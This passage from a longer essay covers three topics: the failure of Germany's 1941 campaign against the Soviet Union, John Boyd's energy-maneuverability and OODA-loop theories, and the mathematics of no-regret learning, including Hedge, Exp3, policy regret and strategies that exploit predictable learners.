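Halder and most of the generals wanted to advance on Moscow. Hitler preferred Leningrad and Ukraine, and he overruled them. On August 25 part of Army Group Center turned south, and within a month the Germans had encircled Kyiv and captured over 600,000 men. In October they attacked towards Moscow and took another 685,000 prisoners. Then the autumn rain turned the roads to mud, as it does every year, and by the middle of the month the army was stuck.

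In November the average German infantry division was at 65 percent strength and the average armored division at 35 percent. Halder still proposed an advance to a line at least 250 kilometers beyond Moscow, as a minimum. The staff officers he was addressing objected, and he settled for taking the city. When a supply officer explained how precarious the position was, Halder agreed that the officer's calculations gave reason to worry, but replied that war also takes a little luck.

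The German attack on Moscow stalled in early December. German intelligence judged that the Soviets were too exhausted to attack, but the Soviets had assembled, unnoticed, a force that outnumbered the Germans two to one at the points chosen for attack. When the counteroffensive came, the German high command took several days to grasp how serious it was. Walther von Brauchitsch, the army's commander in chief, ordered Army Group Center to go on the defensive "after the conclusion of the operation against Moscow". Megargee remarks that these orders were out of date before Brauchitsch issued them. The French had had the same problem at Sedan.

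The Red Army had also been adapting, though decentralization had little to do with it. Davie (2024) describes how shortages during the battle for Moscow forced it to ration munitions and control the stocks centrally, which let it keep up a high tempo with limited supplies. The German army then survived the winter partly because Hitler refused to allow a general retreat. It had no prepared positions to fall back on and no fuel to move its heavy guns. Stalin also helped the Germans by widening the counteroffensive to the entire front, which was more than the Red Army could manage.

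### Why the second campaign failed

German generals later blamed the weather and Hitler's turn to Kyiv. The weather is a poor explanation for the failure as a whole, because the Germans' own timetable gave them fourteen weeks from June 22 to win the war, which ended on September 28, before the mud. The plan was already late when the rain came, and the rain stopped them from rescuing it.

The case about Kyiv is harder to dismiss. R. H. S. Stolfi, quoted in the forum thread *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, argued that Army Group Center could have marched on Moscow in mid-August. By then it was receiving about 24 supply trains a day, up from 14 a month earlier. However, the trains ended near Smolensk, and worn-out trucks had to carry the supplies from there. A march on Moscow would also have left the Soviet armies around Kyiv on its southern flank. Capturing Moscow would have ended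 the war only if the Soviet government had then given up. The Germans made this less likely by killing and starving prisoners and civilians en masse, which left the Soviets little reason to stop fighting. Stahel, in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East*, warns that the generals wrote their memoirs to make themselves look prescient and Hitler solely responsible.

Stahel argues that German operations had failed by the middle of August, before the turn to Kyiv. He uses Clausewitz's idea of the culminating point, at which a weakening attack becomes weaker than the defense. His evidence comes mainly from the war diaries of the two armored groups in the center, on which the plan depended most. These records can't prove that the campaign was "doomed" by August, because a state can collapse politically while its army still has men, as Russia did in 1917. But they show that the Germans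 were using up their mobile forces much faster than they could replace them.

Martin van Creveld put more weight on supply in his 1977 book *Supplying War*. Its chapter on 1941, *Russian roulette*, begins with Hitler's taste for spectacular motorized units and his impatience with building a balanced motorized army. As Weapons and Warfare summarizes the argument, each army group had a single railway line, and supplying an advance to Moscow by road would have taken at least ten times as many trucks as the Germans had. H. G. W. Davie's *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* disputes the related claim that the poor state of the Soviet rail network was to blame, and instead blames the German military's misuse of it. On either account the shortage was foreseeable, and the Germans had foreseen much of it, since their own war games included a three-week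 halt.

Supply problems and Soviet mobilization together hurt the German campaign of 1941. A three-week halt does an attacker little harm if the enemy has no reserves left. In 1940 the Germans crossed the Meuse and reached the sea in a single week, and the French never had three weeks to form a new front. In 1941 every German pause gave the Soviets time to bring up new armies, so the Red Army, though slow and often badly led, had many more chances to correct its mistakes and survived errors that would have defeated the French army.

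A correct count of Soviet reserves would have been most useful before June 22, when Germany could still have called off the invasion. In August, Halder could only have used it to decide to dig in earlier. The December war games had already indicated that the army would be too weak if the Soviets were still fighting beyond Minsk and Kyiv, but the planners went ahead because they were sure this would not happen.

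## 1950s to 1990s: John Boyd's theory of the decision cycle

John Boyd flew fighters for the US Air Force at the end of the Korean War, taught air combat in Nevada for six years, and helped design the F-15 and F-16. After retiring in 1975, he spent two decades turning what he knew about dogfights into a general theory of conflict, with the German victory of 1940 as one of his main examples. He published almost nothing and instead explained his ideas in more than 1,500 briefings, whose slides he kept changing. Boyd never drew the circle of four arrows that is all many people know of his theory.

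### Energy and fast transients

Boyd's first theory was about which of two fighters could outmaneuver the other. He and Tom Christie, a civilian mathematician, developed *energy-maneuverability*, which treats height and speed as two forms of the same resource. A pilot can dive to turn height into speed or climb to turn speed into height, but only the engine adds to the total. The rate at which the total grows is the *specific excess power*:

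specific excess power = (thrust − drag) × speed / weight.

An aircraft's spare power is its thrust minus its drag, multiplied by its speed. Dividing that by its weight gives its specific excess power, the rate at which it could climb without slowing down, and allows heavy and light aircraft to be compared. For example, a fighter that weighs 60 kilonewtons and flies at 200 meters a second, with 40 kilonewtons of thrust and 25 of drag, has a specific excess power of ((40 − 25) / 60) × 200 = 50 meters a second. If a hard turn raises the drag to 55 kilonewtons, the figure becomes −50, and the pilot can keep turning only by losing height or speed.

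Boyd ran these calculations for American and Soviet fighters on computer time charged to dummy accounts. The Air Force nearly court-martialed him before giving him two awards for the work. Grant Hammond, editor of the posthumous collection *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), writes that every Soviet fighter turned out to be more maneuverable than its American counterpart.

The energy diagrams then predicted a close contest between two prototypes, the YF-16 and the YF-17, but when the Air Force flew them against each other, the YF-16 won easily. Boyd attributed this to how quickly it could switch from one maneuver to another, which he called *fast transients*. A fighter that can both lose and gain energy quickly can make a pursuer overshoot, or stay inside the turn of an aircraft trying to escape. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, describe how Boyd moved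 within a single briefing from this result to "waging war" in general. On the last slide, he wrote that whoever can handle the quickest rate of change survives.

### The air war over Korea

Boyd's best-known evidence came from the Korean War, in which he had flown. American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s there. The Sabre's bubble canopy gave its pilot a better view, and the plane could change maneuvers faster. In *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, published by From Balloons to Drones, the historian Stephen Robinson considers the Sabre's success the most prominent evidence in the literature advocating Boyd's theory. Most accounts say ten MiGs were shot down for each Sabre lost.

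The ten-to-one figure comes from wartime claims of 792 MiGs for 78 Sabres. Later estimates are all lower but vary widely. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* gives about eight to one. Michael Hankins, a curator quoted in Air & Space Magazine's *The F-86 Sabre, Hero of the Early Jet Age*, thinks five or six to one is reasonable. In a photo caption, Hanko cites a report by the research institute RAND for a ratio of 1.8 to one overall and about 1.3 to one against Soviet pilots.

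Some overcounting of MiG losses was likely, because gun-camera film could show hits but often not a crash. One Soviet ace recalled MiGs returning with forty or fifty holes in them. Yet Weapons and Warfare's *North Korean MiG-15 at the Chinese Aviation Museum* reports that Sabres shot down 309 MiGs according to post-Soviet sources and 224 according to Chinese archives, plus at least 100 North Korean ones by a defector's guess. These total at least 633, or about eight for each of the 78 Sabres lost. For the ratio to be 1.8, either far fewer MiGs went down or the Americans lost about 350 Sabres in these fights. The estimates can't all be right, and averaging them would make little sense.

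Pilot skill is the main rival explanation. The Air Force museum credits better-trained Sabre pilots, and Hankins says they had a larger advantage over Chinese and North Korean pilots than over Soviet ones. All three groups flew the same aircraft. If the canopy and the fast transients were the main reasons for the advantage, they should have helped against Soviet pilots too, so a ratio of 1.3 against those pilots would suggest that the Sabre itself contributed fairly little. But that figure is second-hand, and the skill of very good Soviet pilots could have offset a real advantage in the aircraft.

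Boyd listed good training among the causes of the kill ratio in Korea. His defenders could add that much of a pilot's skill is reading a situation quickly, which is what his theory is about. But if a better canopy and a better pilot both count as speeding up the decision cycle, the theory can explain almost any kill ratio, so Korea is a weak test of it.

### Why mental models go stale

In a short 1976 essay, "Destruction and Creation", Boyd asked how people form a wrong picture of the world and how they replace it. They build a model from what they have observed. Once it fits, they stop looking for alternatives and refine it, until they observe something it can't explain. Refining the model further from within makes the mismatch worse. Boyd's remedy was to break several existing models into parts, combine some of the parts into a new model, and test it. He later illustrated this with a snowmobile,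 whose parts can be taken from a skier's skis, a motorboat's outboard motor, a bicycle's handlebars and a toy tank's rubber treads.

Boyd supported the argument with three results from mathematics and physics. Kurt Gödel had proved that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Werner Heisenberg had shown that nobody can determine a particle's position and velocity exactly at the same time. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy, or disorder, grows in a closed system. Critics, including the defense analyst James Hasik, say Boyd was arguing by analogy. Chet Richards, who worked on the essay with Boyd, writes in Slightly East of New's *How Boyd used Gödel, Heisenberg, and the Second Law* (2017) that he is "reasonably sure" Boyd meant more than analogies.

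The critics seem right about the physics. In the formula Boyd printed, the uncertainty shrinks as mass grows, so it is far too small to matter for anything as heavy as a soldier. Gödel's proof concerns formal systems, and a general's picture of the enemy isn't one. But Boyd's practical conclusion doesn't depend on either result. A staff can refine its plans for months without noticing that they rest on a false assumption, as the German staff did in 1941 with its estimate of Soviet reserves.

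### The full OODA loop

Boyd used the phrase "observation, orientation, decision, action" for years before he drew a diagram of the process. Richards recalls in Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* that Boyd still described it as a simple sequence in 1989. The only diagram he settled on appeared in 1995 in his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*.

*Observation* takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the results of one's own actions. It feeds forward into *orientation*, where new information interacts with previous experience, cultural traditions and genetic heritage. Here the person also takes ideas apart and recombines them. Orientation feeds forward into *decision*, which Boyd labeled a hypothesis, and decision into *action*, which he labeled a test. Decision and action both feed back into observation, as do the action's effects on the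 world.

Two more arrows, both labeled "implicit guidance and control", start at orientation. One goes straight to action. A pilot who has seen a certain turn a hundred times responds to it without considering options, which saves the time a decision would take. The other arrow goes back to observation, because the pilot knows from experience where to look. This also saves time, but a pilot who has misread the situation may never look at what would correct the mistake.

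The shortcut to action means that a very fast response may depend on much earlier learning. Prussian railway planning and the shared training behind mission command also saved time through earlier preparation. A pilot's trained reflex contains a prediction about what usually follows a given movement, even if the pilot makes no forecast during the fight.

### Getting inside an opponent's loop

Boyd advised commanders to operate inside the opponent's loop, which means changing the situation again before the opponent's response to the previous change takes effect. The slower side observes, interprets and gives an order, but the situation has changed by the time its troops act. At Sedan, for example, the French counterattack was ordered for the evening but did not begin until the next morning. The slower side sees that its action has failed but does not know whether the plan was bad or only late.

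In *Patterns of Conflict*, his longest briefing, Boyd wanted to compress his own side's time and "stretch-out adversary time". The second aim goes beyond the drifting-target model, where a side gains from speed only by cutting its own latency. Suppose the slow side starts with a latency of one day and both *m* and *s* at 1, for an error of 2. If its opponent's moves double the drift and the latency, the error becomes 2² × 2² + 2 = 18, nine times as large.

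According to a summary of the theory quoted in Polk (1999), *A Critique of The Boyd Theory*, the slower side falls further behind with every round until it "ceases to be effective". A difference in speed alone doesn't produce this result. If the situation changes every hour and a headquarters takes three hours to respond, it will always be three hours late, but no later on the tenth round than on the first. It falls further behind if it tries to deal with every change in order. After twelve hours, it will have handled four changes and have eight waiting. It can avoid this backlog by dropping old reports and responding only to the newest. The slow side must also become overloaded or confused to collapse as Boyd describes.

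Boyd thought the confusion would come from danger and distrust. Units that receive late or contradictory orders begin to act on their own understanding of the battle. They stop trusting headquarters and each other, and headquarters spends more time finding out what its own side is doing. Boyd called these fragments "non-cooperative centers of gravity". The opponent may still have most of its soldiers and weapons, but can no longer use them together.

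*Organic Design for Command and Control* is about preventing this on one's own side. Boyd wanted people with different skills to face many situations together, so that they would see events alike and need few explicit messages. Lower units would work at a fast rhythm within the slower rhythm of the levels above. This is close to mission command, but Boyd also wanted senior leaders to keep checking on the units below them. He quoted Martin van Creveld's account of the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who in 1967 flew between units by helicopter and listened in on their radio networks. Gavish once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle at a subordinate's headquarters.

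### Speed and orientation

INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) gives the popular version of the theory as "the shorter OODA loop always wins" and calls it an oversimplification. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff came close to this version in 1996, when their *Joint Vision 2010* promised that American forces would gain "OODA-loop dominance" by going through the four steps much more quickly than their opponents.

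Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. A side that misreads what it sees gains little by acting on it sooner. He wanted action to be irregular and hard to notice as well as fast, since an opponent can learn the pattern of a steady high speed. Brown and Osinga point out that his advice to go through the loop faster is about tactics. At the strategic level, he wrote about adapting over longer periods and breaking the opponent's will. At the level above that, he wrote about national aims that attract the uncommitted.

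Still, the popular version comes partly from Boyd himself. He wrote in his early slides that winning requires a faster tempo than the adversary's, and he often repeated the point. His later work added so much about culture, trust and learning that it became harder to say what evidence would count against the theory. The popular version is easier to test, and the failure of the faster German army in 1941 is a good counterexample to it.

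Boyd's theory also gives only limited support to the idea that a fast side can do well with poor foresight, because it emphasizes orientation, which includes expectations about what an opponent will do next. Boyd didn't think anyone could plan far ahead in detail, but he wanted leaders to study what the enemy valued and feared and how it had acted before. His ideal commander is fast partly because of good expectations about the enemy.

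### From briefing to doctrine

The US Marine Corps adopted the theory more fully than any other service. For five years Boyd taught maneuver warfare to every officer on its basic course at Quantico, Virginia. William Lind, a former adviser to Senator Gary Hart, turned the ideas into a handbook for Marines. General Alfred Gray, the head of the Corps, then made them official in the 1989 manual *Warfighting* (FMFM 1). Polk attributes the theory's appeal to the Marines' expectation that they would often fight first and outnumbered. The manual's 1997 edition, MCDP 1, gives Boyd's ideas at least as much weight.

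The other services mostly adopted the four steps without the rest of Boyd's theory. The Navy used the loop to describe a commander's decision cycle, and the Air Force mentioned it briefly in connection with information. The Army had made agility, defined as reacting faster than the enemy, one of the tenets of its 1986 doctrine. But when it put the loop into a draft manual in 1999, it warned that the model "vastly simplifies an extremely complicated process".

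Greenwood and Hoffman, two retired Marine officers who call themselves "avowed maneuverists", have since proposed a different model for senior staffs. *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, published in the *Marine Corps Gazette*, replaces Boyd's steps with discovery, design, decision, and dissemination and monitoring. They argue that strategy depends less on fast decisions than on understanding the right problem, and they add an explicit assessment of risk, which Boyd's loop lacks. They drop "act" because a high headquarters mostly directs and supports the actions of others. Their model is a proposal, and they still cite the 1997 manual for Marine doctrine.

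### Objections and replies

Robinson's book *The Blind Strategist* (2021) attacks Boyd's use of history. As Greenwood and Hoffman describe the charge, Boyd read history fraudulently, and maneuver warfare then corrupted American strategy and led to the disasters in Iraq and Afghanistan. They call this charge "facile and hyperbolic". Hasik criticizes both Boyd's theory and its legacy in a 2013 article. Brown and Osinga concede that Boyd relied on secondary sources, shared the biases of some of his favorite authors, and picked cases that suited him. In his defense, they say that he also studied how blitzkrieg and guerrilla campaigns fail.

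That defense clears Boyd of dishonesty, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. He read German commanders such as Guderian and Manstein with admiration, and German generals had reasons to flatter themselves in their memoirs. His own categories are also a problem for his theory, because he listed Hitler's generals under maneuver and the Allies who defeated them under attrition, although he made exceptions for Patton and MacArthur. The blame for Iraq and Afghanistan is a separate question, since tactics inspired by bad history can still be good, and governments can misuse both the history and the tactics.

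Other critics accept the loop for dogfights but doubt that it works for armies. A pilot sees the enemy and fires. Robert Bateman, an American Army captain quoted by Polk, pointed out that a senior ground commander rarely has one clear observation and can't act directly. The commander issues orders, which start further decision cycles among subordinates. The British officer Jim Storr went further and denied that the loop exists. He reasoned that a division needing 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out should have a 36-hour loop, yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster.

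Storr's example is evidence against the simple circle but not against Boyd's full diagram, in which observation and orientation never stop. A division can respond to today's events while planning tomorrow's attack, much as the table tennis robot Ace processes several camera readings at once. Polk replies to Bateman that friction on the ground gives more opportunities to the side that handles it better. That reply is plausible for battles but less convincing for strategy, where even Boyd's defenders say that speed matters less.

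An opponent may also not need to react. A garrison with food and strong walls can ignore much of the rapid movement outside. In Korea, MiG pilots in trouble could flee across the Chinese border, where American pilots had orders not to attack, and an advantage in turning could not force them to stay. Boyd allowed for this by writing of events that the adversary "must react to, to survive". His mechanism therefore requires a threat to something the opponent must protect.

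The last objection is that Boyd's own advice to mislead opponents with feints and false impressions works well against a side that responds to everything immediately. A fighter pilot who instantly follows every turn can be led into an overshoot. Boyd would answer that better orientation lets the fast side recognize the trick. But the fast side may need another observation to tell a feint from a real attack, and then it must decide whether to act now or wait, like Clausewitz's commander with a doubtful report.

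### When a faster loop helps

Speed can make up for bad predictions when it allows more attempts. Suppose a careful side makes one attempt at a task, with an 80% chance of success. A fast side with poor judgment has a 50% chance per attempt but can make three attempts in the same period. If the attempts are independent, the fast side succeeds at least once in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of cases.

This works only if failures do little damage and the fast side learns quickly whether each attempt succeeded. If the first failure ends the contest, the fast side's chance is back to 50%. If results arrive only after the period is over, it may abandon an approach that was working. And if all three attempts rest on the same mistaken assumption, they will probably fail together, so its chance could be close to 50% even when failures do no damage. Boyd's demand for better orientation addresses this last case,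 because a side has to change its assumptions between attempts to benefit from making several.

Air combat meets these conditions unusually well. A pilot sees the effect of a turn within seconds and can usually reverse it, and an opponent under attack has to respond. A division can pull a battalion back if a probing attack fails, but this takes hours, and the battalion may be tired or have lost men. A government that has declared war can't withdraw the declaration to try something else, and it may wait months to learn whether its strategy is working.

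## 1956 to 2026: what an adaptive player can guarantee without predicting

Boyd offered no way to calculate what a fast side gains from extra attempts, but mathematicians have one for a player who repeatedly makes the same kind of choice without forecasting. In 1956 David Blackwell worked out when a player can steer the average result of many rounds towards a target, whatever the opponent does. A year later James Hannan showed that, also against any opponent, a player can do nearly as well, on average, as if they had seen all the opponent's moves in advance but had to repeat one action throughout.

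### Regret and Hedge

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the work that followed. In the basic problem, a player picks one of *N* actions each round, receives its payoff, and then learns what every other action would have paid. The player's *regret* is what the best single action would have earned over all the rounds, minus what the player earned. A *no-regret algorithm* makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero on every sequence of payoffs, even one an opponent picked to do the most harm.

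Always picking the action with the best record so far does not achieve this. Hartline gives an example with two actions in which the current leader always scores zero in the next round. The rule therefore never scores, although sticking with either action would have scored in about half the rounds. Reacting faster would not help, because the rule already reacts after every round. Any rule without randomness has the same weakness, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict its next choice and make that choice score zero.

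*Hedge*, which computer scientists also call multiplicative weights, dates from the 1990s and uses randomness to avoid this. It gives every action a starting weight of 1. Each round it picks an action at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights. When the payoffs come in, it multiplies each action's weight by exp(*ηu*), where *u* is that action's payoff and *η* is a fixed learning rate. In one of Hartline's examples a payoff of 1 doubles the weight and a payoff of 0 leaves it alone. If action A pays 1 in the first two rounds and action B pays 1 in the next two, Hedge does as follows:

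| Round | Chance of picking A | Chance of picking B | Action that pays 1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | A | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | A | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1/5 | B | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | B | 0.33 |

The total is 1.7. Either action alone would have earned 2, so the regret is 0.3.

The general guarantee comes from tracking the sum of all the weights. The sum starts at *N*. After *T* rounds it is at least as large as the best action's own weight, which is exp(*η* × that action's total payoff). In each round the logarithm of the sum rises by no more than *η* times Hedge's expected payoff, plus *η*²/8. (The last term comes from a standard inequality for payoffs between 0 and 1.) Putting these together gives

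regret ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.

The first term is the cost of starting out ignorant, which a high learning rate reduces. The second is the cost of overreacting to noise, which a high learning rate increases. The best compromise is *η* = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), and the average regret per round is then at most

√(ln *N* / 2*T*).

Hartline's own proof gives a looser bound of the same shape, 2√(ln *N* / *T*).

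With 10 actions, the tighter bound falls tenfold, from about 0.107 after 100 rounds to 0.0107 after 10,000. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, because it depends on *N* only through its logarithm. With 1,000 actions instead of 10, the bound after 100 rounds rises from 0.107 to 0.186. In a longer game, the player should also react less to each round. With 10 actions, the best learning rate raises the weight of an action with a payoff of 1 by about 54% if the game lasts 100 rounds, but by only 4% if it lasts 10,000.

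This is a strong guarantee in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Whatever mixture of moves the opponent has made, always playing one particular move would have averaged at least 0.5 against it. A player using Hedge can therefore expect to average at least 0.493 over 10,000 rounds without predicting the opponent's moves, however far ahead the opponent plans. The guarantee requires the opponent to choose before seeing the player's random pick, so Hedge would not help against the Tokyo robot hand, which watches a person's fingers and then moves.

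### When results are late, partial or out of date

The *T* in the bound counts only rounds that give the player feedback, so moves that bring no information don't lower the bound. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) quotes a bound for a player who sees the results of only about *m* randomly chosen rounds, against an opponent who has fixed the payoffs in advance. The average regret is at most √(2 ln *N* / *m*). With 10 actions and 100 results, that is 0.215, whether the player has made a thousand moves or a million.

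Delay has a similar effect. If each result arrives *d* rounds late, the player can run *d* + 1 copies of Hedge that take turns, so that each copy has the result of its last move before it moves again. Each copy then plays a shorter game with no delay, and the player's average regret per round over the whole game is at most √((*d* + 1) ln *N* / 2*T*). With 10 actions and a delay of nine rounds, the player needs 1,000 rounds to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.107, compared with 100 rounds when there is no delay.

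Moving faster may therefore gain nothing. Suppose results take a day to come back and the contest lasts 100 days. A player who moves once a day has a bound of 0.107. A player who moves a hundred times a day makes 10,000 moves, but a hundred of them come before the first result arrives, and the bound is also 0.107. A better algorithm can't avoid this in the worst case. If payoffs change only at midnight, the player makes all of a day's moves before seeing any result from that day, and so still has only 100 days to learn from.

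Most real players also see only the payoff of their own action. An army learns how its attack went, but not how an attack elsewhere would have gone. A version of Hedge called Exp3 handles this by dividing each observed payoff by the probability of having picked that action. If an action had a 10% chance of being picked and its payoff was 0.5, Exp3 records 5 for it and 0 for all the others. These records are right on average but very noisy, and the player must keep trying poor actions to maintain them. Hartline quotes a bound of 2.63√(*N* ln *N* / *T*) on the average regret. For 10 actions, the bound exceeds 1 after 100 rounds, so it guarantees nothing, and it is still 0.126 after 10,000.

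Regret also sets a low standard when the best action changes. In the four-round example, switching from A to B at the right moment would have earned 4, twice as much as either action alone. A player can aim for the higher standard by treating every possible schedule of switches as a separate action and running Hedge on the schedules. There are an enormous number of them, but only the logarithm matters. (A shortcut that moves a little weight back to every action each round gives nearly the same bound without listing them.) With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are:

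| Changes of action in the schedule | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 0.068 |
| 99 | 0.196 |

The drifting-target model had the same limit, since an actor could learn the drift only if it held steady for long enough. Faster feedback helps a lot here. If results come a hundred times as often and the best action still changes only nine times, the bound falls from 0.068 to 0.008. The gain depends on how many results arrive between changes, and a player who gets hardly any would need to predict the changes.

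### When the opponent reacts

Regret compares the player's payoff with the payoff another action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. But a real opponent might have moved differently if the player had. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows how badly this comparison can mislead. The paper uses losses instead of payoffs, so lower is better. Suppose one action is a trap. If the player picks it in the first round, every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every action has a loss of 0 in every round.

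A player that falls into the trap loses almost the maximum, yet its regret is zero, because after that first move no action in any later round would have done better. Regret therefore doesn't reflect the mistake of making the first move. Similarly, comparing the options MacArthur had left after China entered the Korean War would not have shown what was wrong with his advance.

A player could achieve low regret by provoking its opponent. If some action makes the opponent respond by making every action equally bad, repeating it keeps regret low forever. Arora and colleagues write that such an algorithm is only learning "how to make its competitors look bad."

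They propose *policy regret* instead, which compares the player's loss with what it would have lost by repeating one action from the start, with the opponent reacting to that repetition. No algorithm can keep average policy regret shrinking against every opponent, because an opponent can set the trap at the action the player is most likely to pick first. With 10 actions, the player has at least a 10% chance of picking that one first. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 a round for as long as the game lasts, since it can't undo its first move.

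An opponent can also use a learner's own calculations against it. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent who copies Exp3's calculations and sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that Exp3 will pick it. With 10 actions, Exp3 drifts towards picking each equally often and loses about 0.1 a round. A player who always repeated one action would lose almost nothing, because each loss would lower the probability that the copied calculations give that action, and so lower the next loss.

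The repair works if the opponent has a limited memory, so that its behavior depends only on the player's current move and the *m* moves before it. The player divides the game into batches longer than *m* rounds, repeats one action throughout each batch, and then gives its learning algorithm the average loss. During the first *m* rounds of a batch, the opponent is still reacting to the previous action. After that, the player sees the losses the new action produces once the opponent has adjusted to it.

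Against an opponent who reacts, the player has to change actions less often to learn which ones are good, and this slows learning. For Exp3, the average policy regret shrinks with the cube root of the number of rounds, so a tenfold improvement takes a thousand times as many rounds instead of a hundred. With 10 actions and an opponent who remembers five moves, the best batches for a game of 10,000 rounds are about 18 rounds long, and the bound on average policy regret is 0.82, which guarantees very little. For a million rounds, the batches are about 85 rounds long and the bound is 0.18. Feng and Loh proved that the cube root is essentially unavoidable, even if the opponent remembers only one move and the player sees the loss that every action would have brought.

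Arora and colleagues compare the limit on memory to a condition used by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved in 2008 that a player can eventually learn in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. Both conditions exclude irreversible moves. A player who might face such a move needs some warning before acting, and none of these algorithms provides it.

### A planner against a learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines how much an opponent who plans ahead can earn against a learner whose algorithm it knows. The benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the planner could get by announcing a strategy, possibly a random mixture, to which the learner then gives its best reply. Against any no-regret learner, the planner can get very close to this value by playing that strategy every round, provided none of the learner's actions is pointless.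 The paper examines whether the planner can do better by changing its strategy over time.

Their example has two actions for the planner and three for the learner. In each cell the planner's payoff comes first, and *ε* is a small positive number:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, *ε* | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner gets 2 if it plays Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it can't get this by commitment. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the planner gets −2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, the learner's best reply is Left or Right, and neither gives the planner more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

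Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, *ε* is 0.1, and the planner plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. The learner always plays whichever action has the best total so far, which is roughly how Hedge behaves in a long game.

- In rounds 1 to 500 the planner plays Top. Left earns the learner 0.1 a round and builds up a total of 50, while Right stays at 0 and Mid falls to −500. The learner plays Left, and the planner gets nothing.
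- In rounds 501 to 550 the planner plays Bottom. Left now costs the learner 1 a round, but it takes 50 rounds to use up Left's good record.
- In rounds 551 to 1,000 the planner keeps playing Bottom. Mid would pay the learner 1 a round, but its total is still −450 from the first half, so the learner plays Right. The planner collects 2 a round until Mid's total finally reaches 0, just as the game ends.

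The planner earns 900, or 0.9 a round. With a smaller *ε* and a longer game, the average approaches 1 a round. A real Hedge learner shifts its choices gradually, so in a game of only 1,000 rounds the planner would earn noticeably less than that, but still well above 0.

The learner updates its records after every round but responds late because hundreds of rounds of old evidence outweigh the new evidence. The planner moves no faster than the learner and changes its action only once in the game. It wins because it knows how the learner will react to that change, much as Takenaka knew how the robot Ace would return a plain serve.

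The learner has zero regret in this example. It gains 50 in the first half, loses 50 after the switch, and then earns nothing, for a total of 0, and no single action would have earned more. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) shows that regret stays low in this game for every learner that, like this one, rarely plays actions whose past average is clearly worse. The paper concludes that "predictable" describes such learners better than "exploitable", and cites work in which both sides benefit. That seems fair for some economic games, but in this one a learner who foresaw the switch could have earned 550 by playing Left and then Mid.

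The same trick works in auctions. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can start with low prices, so that aggressive bids do well, and then raise prices. The bidder's algorithm keeps bidding aggressively because those bids did well in the past. According to Hartline, the seller can capture all the gains from trade this way.

Forgetting the past faster isn't enough to protect a learner from a planner. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a learning method that has low regret on every stretch of the game, so old results can't keep it from adapting for long. In a game with three actions on each side, a planner who changes action whenever the learner has fully committed to one still earns half a point per round, more than the Stackelberg value of a third of a point.

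### Defenses

The trick fails in constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, so the planner can gain only what the learner loses. Deng and colleagues prove that in these games no planner can average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner, apart from an amount that shrinks as the game goes on.

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, worked out where the small remaining gain comes from when the learner uses Hedge. Up to (ln *N*)/*η* in total comes from the time the learner takes to abandon poor actions. Up to *ηT*/2 more comes from the learner changing its choice only between rounds, and a learner that updated continuously would not lose this amount. With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between −1 and 1, a well-chosen learning rate limits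 each part to about 107 points, or 0.011 a round, so updating faster helps only slightly.

Looking more than one round ahead is worth equally little in these games when they last many rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, consider an opponent who knows the learner's current probabilities and picks the best reply to them each round. In a zero-sum game, that opponent's total comes within the learner's regret bound of the best total that any plan could achieve. An adaptive player can therefore largely do without foresight in a zero-sum contest with many rounds. Few wars or business contests are zero-sum, however, because both sides can lose by fighting on and gain by stopping.

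In other games the learner can protect itself by keeping its *swap regret* low. Swap regret measures how much better the learner would have done by replacing each action it used with the best alternative for the rounds in which it played that action. In the planner's game above, when the learner switches to Right, only the rounds in which it plays Right count in the comparison for that action. Mid would earn one point more in each of those rounds, so the learner soon moves to Mid and the planner gets −2. Deng and colleagues prove that low swap regret holds the planner to the Stackelberg value in every game of this kind. If the learner has only two actions, low ordinary regret is enough because it implies low swap regret.

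A learner can get low swap regret by running a copy of Hedge for each action and combining their advice. Hartline gives an average bound of 2√(*N* ln *N* / *T*), so with 10 actions the learner needs ten times as many rounds as Hartline's bound for Hedge requires. Even as swap regret falls, the planner may keep earning more than its Stackelberg value for a long time. In another of Hartline's examples, the planner gains 1 whenever the learner plays Left, and the learner would gain only 0.01 by switching to Right. The Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner whose swap regret is down to 0.001 a round may still play Left a tenth of the time, which gives the planner 0.1 a round.

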